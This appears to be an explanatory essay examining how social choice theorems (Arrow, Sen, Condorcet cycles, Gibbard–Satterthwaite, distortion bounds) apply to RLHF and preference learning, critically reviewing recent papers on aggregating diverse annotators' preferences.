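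What people read is their own business, so Prude should decide between reading the book and nobody reading it. Prude prefers that nobody read it, which rules out Prude reading it. Lewd should likewise decide between reading it and nobody reading it, and prefers to read it, which rules out nobody reading it. That leaves Lewd reading it, but both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so unanimity rules this out too, leaving no option.

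The clash arises because each man cares more about the other's reading than about his own. A rule that counted only what people want for themselves would avoid it. Similarly, if two users each decide whether their own chatbot tells crude jokes, they come into conflict only if they care whether the other's does.

### From the theorems to RLHF

Mishra applies both theorems to RLHF, and the argument rests on four premises.

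1. Every annotator has a complete and consistent ranking of the model's possible outputs.
2. RLHF combines these rankings into one collective preference, so the developer is using a voting rule, whether or not they have chosen one.
3. A democratic rule has to meet Arrow's conditions. Since none does, no rule is uniquely right, and two developers with the same annotators may build different models.
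4. Everyone has some private preferences over which others should have no say, such as a student's wish not to encounter language they find racist. By Sen's theorem, no rule that respects unanimity can protect more than one person's private preferences.

Mishra concludes that an AI system built by democratic RLHF cannot respect everyone's private preferences and will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

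The second premise is true, because an ordinary reward model applies a voting rule. But the claim about every user doesn't follow from the theorems. Arrow and Sen proved that every rule fails for some possible set of rankings, which may not be the rankings that real annotators have. If all the annotators agreed about everything, even a crude rule would suit them all.

Mishra's own illustration of Sen's theorem contains no conflict between individual decisions and shared preferences. One annotator most wants the model to stay neutral on whether a political party is fascist, and would rather it call the party fascist than deny it. The other prefers denial, then neutrality, then calling the party fascist. Mishra lets the second annotator decide between denial and neutrality. The model can issue the denial, which respects that decision and overrides no preference that the two share.

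### Giving up one condition at a time

If people's preferences follow a pattern, the rule doesn't have to work for every possible combination of rankings. Suppose the only question is how much to lend, and each annotator has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd. The winning amount is the median favourite, with as many people wanting more as wanting less.

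The length, formality or caution of an answer may work like this. Lending, refusing and paying the bill do not fit on a line in any order, because the middle one of three options on a line is never anyone's last choice, and each option in the table is somebody's last choice.

Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect ratings, which carry more information than rankings. If annotators rate each response from 0 to 10, a rule that compares average ratings meets all five of Arrow's conditions, with ratings in place of rankings. But the averages are meaningful only if one person's 8 expresses the same strength of preference as another's. Suppose Ann rates lending 9 and refusing 5, while Ben rates lending 4 and refusing 6. Lending wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If Ben expresses the same opinion using the whole scale, rating lending 0 and refusing 10, refusing wins by 7.5 to 4.5. His ratings alone don't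 show which version reflects how much he cares.

If a rule must ignore such differences because nobody can tell what they mean, the ratings don't help. Stretching and shifting Ben's scale can turn his ratings of lending and refusing into any two numbers in the same order, so the rule can use only their order. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result then applies again. A developer who wants to use the strength of people's preferences therefore needs some basis for comparing it between people.

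Many theorists would rather give up independence. In the earlier example with the lecture, the Borda rule put the kind refusal first because the 40 opponents of lending ranked lending below even the lecture. If they had ranked the lecture last, lending would have come first. Independence forbids this change because nobody would have changed their mind about whether lending was better than the kind refusal.

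Eric Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (2025) that the condition is too strict. Someone who ranks other options between refusing and lending probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks those two side by side. Maskin's weaker condition lets the collective order of two options also depend on what each person ranks between them. He proves that the Borda rule is the only rule that meets this weaker condition and Arrow's other conditions, treats all voters and all options alike, and satisfies some mild further requirements.

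Maskin's theorem supports the rule that RLHF already follows, but it is less convincing for chatbots than for elections because it takes the list of options as given. A language model may happen to write a bad refusal, or five versions of the same answer, and then the number of responses ranked between two options is a poor guide to how much anyone cares about the difference.

(Real reward models can also break unanimity, but Arrow's theorem isn't the reason. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case in which a model with parameters of limited size contradicts the only annotator in its training data.)

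Arrow's and Sen's theorems both concern choosing one outcome for everybody. A chatbot that gives different users different answers doesn't need a collective ranking of those answers, but it still needs one for rules that apply to all users.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) discusses other ways RLHF differs from an election. RLHF has no fixed list of options, and it has to score every response instead of choosing a winner. Some traditional conditions therefore have no clear meaning, such as the requirement that an option win if a majority rank it first. Others need rewriting, such as unanimity, which Dai and Fleisig extend to people who were never annotators and responses that no one has compared.

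Their version of majority rule changes the rule as well as the setting. It requires one response to score higher than another if people prefer it on average, weighted by how strongly they prefer it. This is not majority rule, because one person with a strong preference can outweigh two with weak ones. It also again requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences.

These differences make fairness easier in one way and harder in another. A group that loses on family loans may win on many other prompts, so losing one "election" matters less. But a rule that is fair to the responses people compared may be unfair to the ones they didn't, a problem Arrow did not have to consider. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to infer from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, because the conditions a rule should meet depend on the decision.

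### When no answer suits everyone

Other impossibility arguments don't rely on voting rules. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each group judges every action in every situation as either acceptable or unacceptable. It calls a policy universally aligned if the policy takes only actions that all groups accept, and argues that no policy can meet this standard if groups disagree and the system has to act.

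The stated assumptions don't quite guarantee the result. They require only that two groups disagree about some action, and another action might be acceptable to both. For instance, one group may accept lending and the other may not, while both accept paying the bill. The result does follow if, in some situation, no action is acceptable to everyone, but then it is true almost by definition.

Habib and colleagues also argue that a policy that maximises total welfare can be misaligned with every group. In their example, each group accepts only its own action, and the policy takes all the actions equally often. With four groups, each one sees an unacceptable action three times out of four. But splitting evenly is a decision about fairness, and maximising welfare doesn't require it. Exactly one group approves of each action, so total approval is the same whatever the policy does, and a policy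 that always took one group's action would satisfy that group completely.

The last result is more informative because it allows degrees of approval. Suppose each group values its own favourite action at 1 and any other group's favourite at 0.2, and counts a policy as aligned if the average is at least 0.5. If the policy alternates between the favourites of two groups, each group gets an average of 0.6, which is enough. With three groups, the average falls to about 0.47, which is too low for any of them. Taking turns therefore stops working once there are enough incompatible groups. But the result assumes no compromise action exists. If all three groups valued some action at 0.6, the policy could satisfy them all by taking it every time.

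Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) is about conflicts between principles. Philosophers have proved that no ranking of possible populations can satisfy several widely shared ideas at once about when one population is better than another. Eckersley argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives therefore shouldn't maximise a single objective. It should leave some options unranked, or be uncertain which of several rankings is right.

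Eckersley proves that conflicts between principles require a minimum amount of uncertainty. If five principles demand comparisons that form a circle, for example, every complete ranking breaks at least one of them. A system that divides its confidence among rankings must then be at most 80 per cent confident in at least one of the five principles. A better voting rule can't solve this problem, because it would exist even if the system had only one person to please. But Eckersley doesn't prove that uncertainty prevents a system from acting well.

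### Majorities that go round in a circle

The three rankings in the proof of Arrow's theorem also cause trouble for majority voting. Suppose a third of the annotators hold each ranking. Two thirds then prefer lending to refusing, two thirds prefer refusing to paying the bill, and two thirds prefer paying the bill to lending. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. Each annotator's preferences are consistent, but whichever option the chatbot advises, there is another that two thirds of the annotators prefer.

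Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, assuming no ties, some reward model can match the majority preference on every pair of responses if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. No scores can fit a cycle, but without one the responses can be ranked and scored in that order.

They then calculate how likely cycles are if at least three annotators rank the responses at random. Every response has a fixed weight. Each annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way, independently of the other annotators. The weights stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are, so no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest. As the number of responses grows, the chance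 of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially, and the chance that some response beats all the others goes to zero. With three annotators, this second chance falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses.

Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained by RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. But under their assumptions, each response has a weight, and the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model could describe the population's preferences perfectly. If the weights differ, the population's majority preferences also contain no cycles.

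The cycles appear because a few annotators are a noisy sample of the population, and adding responses creates more close contests whose results the noise can change. With a fixed list of responses, a developer could remove the cycles by asking more people. The theorem also counts a cycle among any three responses, including three bad ones that no sensible policy would produce. So its cycles are mostly an engineering limit. They would be fundamental only if the population's own preferences were cyclic, and a model of random rankings can't show whether they are.

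### How often cycles occur

A simple test is to look for a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. If there is none, the leading options are tied or form a cycle. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots.

| Votes | Number | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
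| United States elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The online polls are more like RLHF than the elections are. The polls with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and only 33 ballots, whereas the Australian elections had about 48,000 voters each. Ties and chance majorities are common with so few ballots, which fits the explanation that cycles often come from small samples.

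How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on what people are ranking. The 2022 paper *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* found one in 86 per cent of a large and varied collection of rankings, but in only 37 per cent of those that ranked cities. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings, at least one city was unbeaten but tied with others. In the remaining 35 per cent, every city lost to at least one other. These results suggest that cycles are more likely when options differ in many ways at once, as cities do and as answers to an open question may.

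When cycles do occur in large elections, they can depend on a handful of votes. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. There would have been no cycle if eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead.

There is much less evidence for AI preference data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the paper. But those votes compare models over many prompts, so they can hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

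Some reported cycles don't concern people's preferences. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters ranking language models, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of a benchmark's 57 subjects. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs each cycle in its cyclic dataset artificially, by judging each pair of responses on a different criterion, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for the next.

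Nasipuri and colleagues use better data, from 2,710 votes in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic of debate. An ordinary reward model with fixed features reversed 22.7 per cent of the majority preferences that weren't unanimous. Cycles can't explain this, because the researchers had left out enough preferences to break any cycle, and their own method reversed only 1.7 per cent of those that remained. When unanimous preferences are included, the share fell from 17.5 to 1.4 per cent. In this dataset, then, a developer could avoid most of the reversals by fitting the scores differently.

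### Choosing by lottery

If majority preferences form a cycle, then whichever response is chosen, a majority prefers another. A maximal lottery instead gives each response a probability. The probabilities depend on the margin between each pair of responses, which is the share of people who prefer the first to the second minus the share who prefer the reverse. In the three-group example, lending beats refusing, refusing beats paying the bill, and paying the bill beats lending, each by a margin of one third. If two chatbots each chose responses with their own probabilities and annotators compared the results, a chatbot using a maximal lottery would, on average, never lose to a rival.

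A chatbot that always advises lending loses by a third to one that always advises paying the bill. A chatbot that tosses a coin between lending and refusing does better. It draws with the one that advises paying the bill, because it loses by a third half the time and wins by a third the other half. But it loses by an average of a sixth to a chatbot that always advises lending, because it draws when it advises lending and loses by a third when it advises refusing. Only a chatbot that gives all three responses with equal probability never loses on average, whatever its rival advises. Against one that always advises lending, for example, it draws, loses and wins equally often.

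Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for these probabilities through training. The developer first fits a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. The model can represent a cycle because it compares pairs instead of scoring each response separately. Two policies, usually versions of the same one, then answer the same prompt. The preference model compares their answers, and training makes the winning kind of answer more likely.

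In the three-group example, a policy that always advised lending would learn that paying the bill wins, then that refusing wins, and then that lending wins again. To stop this cycle, the developer can penalise both policies for drifting away from the starting model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this game has exactly one equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. With a weak penalty, the equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third.

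An ordinary reward model might do just as well here. Each response wins half its comparisons on average, so all three get the same score and the policy keeps the starting model's probabilities. The methods differ when the margins are unequal. Todd and Volić report that in a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Resnick has the best total margin, 258 against Hutchinson's 253, so the Borda rule would elect him. In a three-way cycle, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a chance proportional to the margin between the other two, so Hutchinson would get 62 per cent, Manigo 33 per cent and Resnick only 5 per cent.

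Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning for preserving minority preferences, but it does so only in some cases. They prove that, without a penalty or ties, Nash learning randomises if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. In the lecture example, it always advises lending, although 40 per cent of people rank lending last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colours in place of responses, and calls the Borda rule's choice of the compromise counterintuitive.

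Randomising has its own drawbacks. In the three-group example, each group gets its favourite response a third of the time and its least favourite just as often. Two users who ask the same question may get opposite advice purely by chance. This may be tolerable for family loans, but would be harder to accept for medical treatment or for deciding which dangerous requests to refuse. Near-copies also remain a problem. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of a response do no harm to a maximal lottery, but that approximate copies can affect it however close they are to the original.

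### Annotators who misreport

All these methods work as intended only if annotators answer honestly. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if three or more options can win and people may have any preferences, every voting rule that picks a single winner either has a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the result to annotators who want to influence the trained policy. They show that a method that never rewards annotators for misreporting their preferences must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed actions. In the worst case, such a method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare. For example, following one annotator out of 100 serves the group badly if the other 99 want something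 else.

Methods that do reward misreporting can be just as bad. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case for one method designed to maximise average welfare, in which a single annotator disagrees with all the others. By claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about, this annotator can reduce average welfare from nearly the maximum to almost nothing.

In one proposed method, the developer estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, then takes the median for each feature. Suppose five annotators value brevity at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The mean is 4.6 and the median is 4. If the last annotator claims a value of 90 instead, the mean rises to 20.8 but the median is still 4. The method also allows for uncertainty by judging each policy on a pessimistic estimate of its welfare. Annotators may still gain a little by misreporting, because the estimates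 are imperfect, but the limit on that gain halves when each annotator makes four times as many comparisons.

This approach avoids the theorem's conclusion by restricting which preferences people can have and what the policy can do. The policy must be able to adjust every feature separately, so that each becomes a choice of a point on a scale, like the size of a loan. But many features of text are linked. For example, an answer that covers every detail can't also be as short as possible.

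Dai and Fleisig consider misreporting less pressing in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a score. This is plausible for paid annotators who each see a few pairs and know nothing about the other answers, but less plausible for a public consultation on a short, published list of responses, where organised groups can work out which false rankings would help them.

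## What comparisons hide about how strongly people care

Even when an annotator honestly picks response X over response Y, the developer learns only which one the annotator prefers, not how strongly. A developer who wants to maximise welfare, the average benefit to the population, needs to know both.

### Equal win rates, unequal welfare

Suppose we measure preferences in the units of the Bradley–Terry formula, so that someone who prefers X to Y by 1 unit picks X 73 per cent of the time. In each of these three populations, X wins half of its comparisons with Y.

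| Population | Preferences | X's win rate | X's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nobody prefers either | 50% | 0 |
| Split | One third prefer X by 2.20, two thirds prefer Y by 0.85 | 50% | 0.17 |
| Mirror image | One third prefer Y by 2.20, two thirds prefer X by 0.85 | 50% | −0.17 |

In the split population, a third of people prefer X and pick it 90 per cent of the time, while the other two thirds prefer Y and pick X 30 per cent of the time, so X wins half its comparisons. The first group prefers X by 2.20 and the second prefers Y by 0.85, so X is better on average, because a third of 2.20 is more than two thirds of 0.85. If the preferences are reversed, Y is better on average. The vote is even in both cases, and adding annotators would only confirm that.

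The win rate underweights strong preferences because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. If someone's preference for X doubles from 2.20 to 4.40, their chance of picking it rises only from 90 to 99 per cent. The win rate would reveal the average strength of preference if the chance of picking X rose in a straight line with that strength. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any other shape it doesn't, even for one prompt and two responses.

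Casper and colleagues give an example in which comparisons favour a reliably mediocre option. An evaluator always values one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but at 0 in the other 60 per cent because they overlook its merits. The first kind wins most comparisons, although the evaluator values the second at 4 on average.

Differences between people can have the same effect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three equally common types of reader. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and the medium one only 1, but the medium one wins 50.3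 per cent of its comparisons with either of them. It therefore has the highest Borda score, and ordinary training favours it. This is a mistake if the goal is average benefit. But a developer who cared most about the worst-off reader might choose the medium summary deliberately, because it is the only one that has some value to every reader.

### What one comparison per person cannot reveal

A developer cannot, in general, infer which groups of people produced a set of comparisons if each person makes one anonymous comparison. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average reward from such data if there are at least two responses and two types of people, and if the chance that a person chooses a response varies continuously with how strongly they prefer it.

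One of their proofs concentrates the same total preference in fewer and fewer people. If everyone prefers X to Y by 1, X wins 73 per cent of the time. If one person in ten prefers X by 10 and the rest are indifferent, the average lead is still 1, but X wins only 55 per cent. If one person in a hundred prefers it by 100, X wins 50.5 per cent. The data get closer to coin tosses while the average lead stays the same, so no fixed number of comparisons is enough for every population. This version of the proof needs preferences of unlimited strength, but the three populations in the table show that moderate preferences also cause problems.

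Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that we can learn only the overall split from anonymous forced choices between each pair of responses. The same split can come from people who waver, people who want different things, or people who have no preference and choose at random because the form requires an answer. Any test that uses only these choices to tell apart two populations with the same split will be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

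### How much welfare a method can lose

A developer who can't be sure of finding the best response can still ask how bad the chosen one might be. Social choice theorists measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best welfare, while one with a distortion of 2 delivers half of it in the worst case.

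Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply this measure to preference learning. They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−k(u(X) − u(Y)))

where u(X) and u(Y) are what the responses are worth to that person. The number k describes how sharply people choose, and is the same for everyone. With k at 5, someone who values X at 1 and Y at 0 picks X 99 per cent of the time, while someone who values X only 0.1 higher picks it 62 per cent of the time.

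They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k)

however many people take part. When k is large, this is about half of k. It is 2.5 when k is 5. When k is 1, it is only 1.08, because the curve is then nearly straight over the range that matters.

The proof constructs a population in which the best response is impossible to find. In an example with a hundred responses, a fifth of the people value the best one at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With k at 5, the best response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, since a few people who strongly prefer it balance many who slightly prefer something else. The other responses also tie with one another, so nothing in the data distinguishes the best response from the other 99. But its average value is 0.20, while each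 of the others averages 0.08.

If people made several comparisons each, a method could in principle detect that some of them keep choosing the special response. Gölz and colleagues show that many sensible methods would still fail. If slightly fewer people favour the special response, it narrowly loses to every other response, and the bound then applies to any method that gives such a response no more than an equal share of the probability. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both do this, which most people would consider a virtue in a voting rule.

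Nash learning, which searches for a policy that no rival beats on average, achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per person. Its policy must therefore win at least half of its comparisons with the policy best for welfare. Gölz and colleagues enclose the Bradley–Terry curve between two straight lines to calculate the factor by which a policy's welfare can fall short of the best while it still wins half the time. This factor matches the one in the lower bound. The result holds whichever pairs the developer chooses to compare, and when a penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, provided that the best policy is subject to the same restriction.

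RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, its distortion is at least about k when k is large, and at most the square of the Nash figure. This upper bound is 6.4 when k is 5. With a restriction on drift, the distortion can be far worse.

Suppose 97 per cent of people value response A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3 per cent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. With k at 5, B beats C in 3.6 per cent of comparisons and A beats C in 3.2 per cent. If almost all the comparisons involve C, the reward model will score B above A. This would do no harm if the policy could readily produce C, which scores highest. But if the starting model almost never writes C, the restriction on drift keeps C rare, and training favours B over A, although A provides more than six times as much benefit. In similar examples with k at 10, the ratio of A's benefit to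 B's can reach about 600. The ratio has no upper limit if the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently.

These extreme cases depend on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model writes. In ordinary RLHF, annotators often compare responses written by the starting model itself. Gölz and colleagues don't know how high RLHF's distortion can get in that case, only that it can exceed that of Nash learning.

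We also can't infer much about typical losses from a worst case, or even tell which method is better for a particular population. In the earlier example with the lecture, Nash learning selects lending, but the Borda rule selects the kind refusal, which provides more welfare if each step up a ranking is worth the same to everyone. A ratio can also make a loss look larger than it is. In the example with a hundred responses, a distortion of 2.5 corresponds to a loss of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gölz and colleagues themselves consider the Nash guarantee quite reasonable. If people pick the worst response over the best in 1% of comparisons, k is about 4.6 and the distortion is at most 2.34.

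### Guarantees for groups

Average welfare can be high while a particular group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends the Nash guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance. The method still needs only one comparison per person, but it also uses information the system has about its users, such as their settings and custom instructions, and can answer different users differently.

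A user may be a beginner, a parent and a French speaker, and still has to get one answer. If groups didn't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning once for each, but training separately for every combination of 20 groups could require about a million policies, most with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep a set of response probabilities for each group, combine those of the groups a user belongs to, and update them after that user's comparison. The data required grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups need proportionally more people in the sample.

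Each group then gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single set of probabilities for that group. This guarantee can't be improved if group membership is unrelated to people's preferences. But if the members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy is free to give it, the distortion approaches 1, because how strongly people prefer a response doesn't matter when they all want it. In the split population, for example, a system that could recognise who preferred X would give X to them and Y to everyone else.

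Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured welfare with ratings they had held back. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning, which means this group lost about 7 per cent of the achievable welfare instead of 22 per cent. Both figures are low compared with the theoretical worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than answering an open question.

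### Asking for more than one comparison

Asking each person about the same pair twice distinguishes the indifferent population from the split one. Indifferent people contradict themselves half the time. In the split population, the one-third who prefer X contradict themselves 18 per cent of the time and the others 42 per cent, for an average of 34 per cent. Two different people from the split population still disagree half the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates, here 16 points, measures how much of the disagreement is lasting. Adding a "no preference" option gives a separate measure of how many people chose only because they had to.

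Two answers still don't show which side cares more, because people in the mirror-image population also contradict themselves 34 per cent of the time. A third answer helps, because people in the split population choose X all three times in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent in the mirror image. This evidence is weak, and it depends on people answering afresh each time. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it provides no new information about how strongly they feel.

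It may be more efficient to ask each person about different pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to identify the whole mixture of types. The developer can then pursue goals other than the highest average reward. A response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, but a developer who cares about equality would prefer the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to make that choice, even in this restricted model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that identifying the mixture requires rankings of three or more responses, which is too strong as a general rule because two linked comparisons from the same person can be enough.

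Other kinds of evidence may also work. Halpern and colleagues describe a result showing that asking people to pick the best of three responses, instead of the better of two, identifies essentially everything about their preferences, again under assumptions about how those preferences are structured. They also mention response times. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, and a website can record the time without asking anything extra. But people also take longer when the responses are long or when they read slowly, so a developer would have to allow for both.

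The impossibility result is therefore fundamental only for a developer who has a single anonymous comparison from each person.

### When the developer knows people's types

Shirali and colleagues examine how much a developer can gain from this extra information when using methods such as direct preference optimisation, which skip the reward model.

Two labels from the same person make it possible to estimate how much preferences vary and adjust the training formula accordingly. In a small simulation, this moved the policy closer to the one with the highest average reward. But the correction is approximate, and it wouldn't help in the split population. Preferences vary by the same amount there as in the mirror image, so the corrected formula still rates X and Y equally.

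If the developer knows everyone's type and can get a label from each type for every pair, they can find the average strength of preference exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all the types agree. The split population can be treated as three equally large types, one that picks X 90 per cent of the time and two that pick it 30 per cent. The chance that all three pick X is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 8.1 per cent. The chance that all three pick Y is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.9 per cent. The natural logarithm of 8.1/4.9 is 0.50, and dividing by the number of types gives 0.17, which is X's average lead. This works because multiplying the chances adds the strengths of the preferences.

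However, the method discards 87 per cent of the labelled pairs in this example, and unanimity becomes rarer as the number of types grows. Ten indifferent types would agree on only one pair in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any other direct training loss that reliably leads to the best policy must also ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

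They also tested the unanimity method on the language model Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary direct training ranked responses in the same order as the average reward in 67.4 per cent of cases, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 71.7 per cent. For separate reward models, the figure rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent. The comparison favours the unanimity method because the researchers kept asking the simulated users until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people. The 89.6 per cent figure also suggests that ignoring the differences between people can do limited harm when the population isn't designed to make those differences a problem.

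The theorem applies only to direct training, so it does not establish a fundamental limit. A developer can instead fit a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the result to relabel the data. This method uses every comparison and leads to the best policy if each type's rewards can be learned, but it requires training and storing several models.

### Comparing one person's intensity with another's

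So far, we have assumed that a preference of 2.20 means the same thing for everybody. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that science cannot support such comparisons between people, because we can observe what they choose but have no way to test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's.

In preference learning, comparing how strongly different people care depends on assuming that equally strong preferences produce equally consistent choices. Suppose the people who prefer X in the split population choose twice as consistently as the others for the same strength of feeling. Their lead of 2.20 for X is then worth only 1.10 in the others' units, and Y becomes the better response by 0.20. Their choices would be the same whether or not this was true, so asking them again, or asking more people like them, couldn't settle it. Consistency can also be a poor guide to intensity.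 Almost everyone would choose ten pounds over nine every time, but few would care much about the difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar gap between a single person's behaviour and values. One answer to Robbins, like theirs, is to add an assumption. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people constantly compare one another's satisfactions by imagining themselves in the other person's place, assuming that people with similar backgrounds and temperaments react in similar ways. No experiment can prove this assumption, but we need something like it to believe that other people have feelings at all. A sceptic who rejects it would therefore have to give up that belief as well as welfare economics.

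Rough comparisons of how strongly people care are often enough. In Amartya Sen's example of Nero playing the fiddle while Rome burned, we can be sure that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to weigh his pleasure against their suffering. A developer can similarly check how much the weights could change before a different response came out best. In the split population, X is better as long as one unit of preference among its supporters counts for at least 77 per cent of a unit among the others. That is a narrow margin, so the developer shouldn't put much trust in the result. The margin is wider in the example with a hundred responses, where the special response is the best unless its supporters' units count for less than 40 per cent of everyone else's.

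One can also treat the common scale as a rule of fairness instead of a measurement. Robbins accepted that one might assume people have equal capacities for satisfaction, provided one recognised that the assumption was ethical and not scientific. Shirali and colleagues likewise call how to combine rewards a social and policy question, and say that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

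In 1975 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon went further and questioned whether the strength of a preference is what should count. A man might give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument would still be weaker than his claim to help with getting enough to eat. If Scanlon is right, the case for telling poor students about the Pell Grant rests on what they stand to lose, not on how much they want to hear about it. A developer can learn what they stand to lose from facts about college costs, which comparisons between responses don't contain.

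Every method gives people's answers some weight, so refusing to compare how strongly people care doesn't make a system neutral. In an ordinary reward model, an annotator who always picks the same response moves the win rate five times as far from one half as an annotator who picks it 60 per cent of the time, whether or not the first annotator cares five times as much.

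## How much data and computation diverse preferences require

Most of the remedies so far need more data, such as repeated questions, several comparisons from each person, or enough comparisons to fit a model for every group. This is an engineering limit if developers can meet the need with more resources. Some researchers argue that the data and computation needed to represent everybody grow so fast that no developer could supply them, which would make preference learning for a diverse population intractable.

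### Polynomial and exponential growth

Casper and colleagues called a problem tractable if developers could reasonably solve it within RLHF. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, for tasks where the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the task's size n, such as n² or n³. This is called polynomial growth. In exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, adding one to the size multiplies the work by a fixed factor. The table shows how long a computer performing a billion steps a second would take.

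| Size n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 50 | 125 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

Faster computers hardly help with exponential growth. If the computation required doubles each time n increases by one, a machine a thousand times as fast can only handle an n about ten larger in the same time. But exponential growth is manageable if n stays small. Nor does polynomial growth guarantee that a particular task is feasible, since it can still require more computation than is available.

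### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, argue that no RLHF system can have all three of these properties:

1. Representativeness. The system's estimate of how much people value its policy, on average, is within ε of the true average for the population.
2. Tractability. The number of samples and the amount of computation grow only polynomially as the problem gets larger and ε gets smaller.
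3. Robustness. If something disturbs the system, such as a hostile prompt, corrupted training data or a change in its users, the policy's average value stays above a set minimum with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

According to the paper, a system for the whole world with ε below 0.01 and δ below 0.001 needs at least on the order of 2^d operations, where d is the number of dimensions along which contexts vary. It also states that developers now collect 1,000 to 10,000 samples from similar annotators, but would need 10 to 100 million to truly represent the global population.

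The paper claims to prove the trilemma but contains only an "Informal Trilemma Statement". It has no appendix and derives neither the exponential bound nor the figure of 10 to 100 million. Its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" that may overstate the requirements. The claims could still be true, so they need separate testing.

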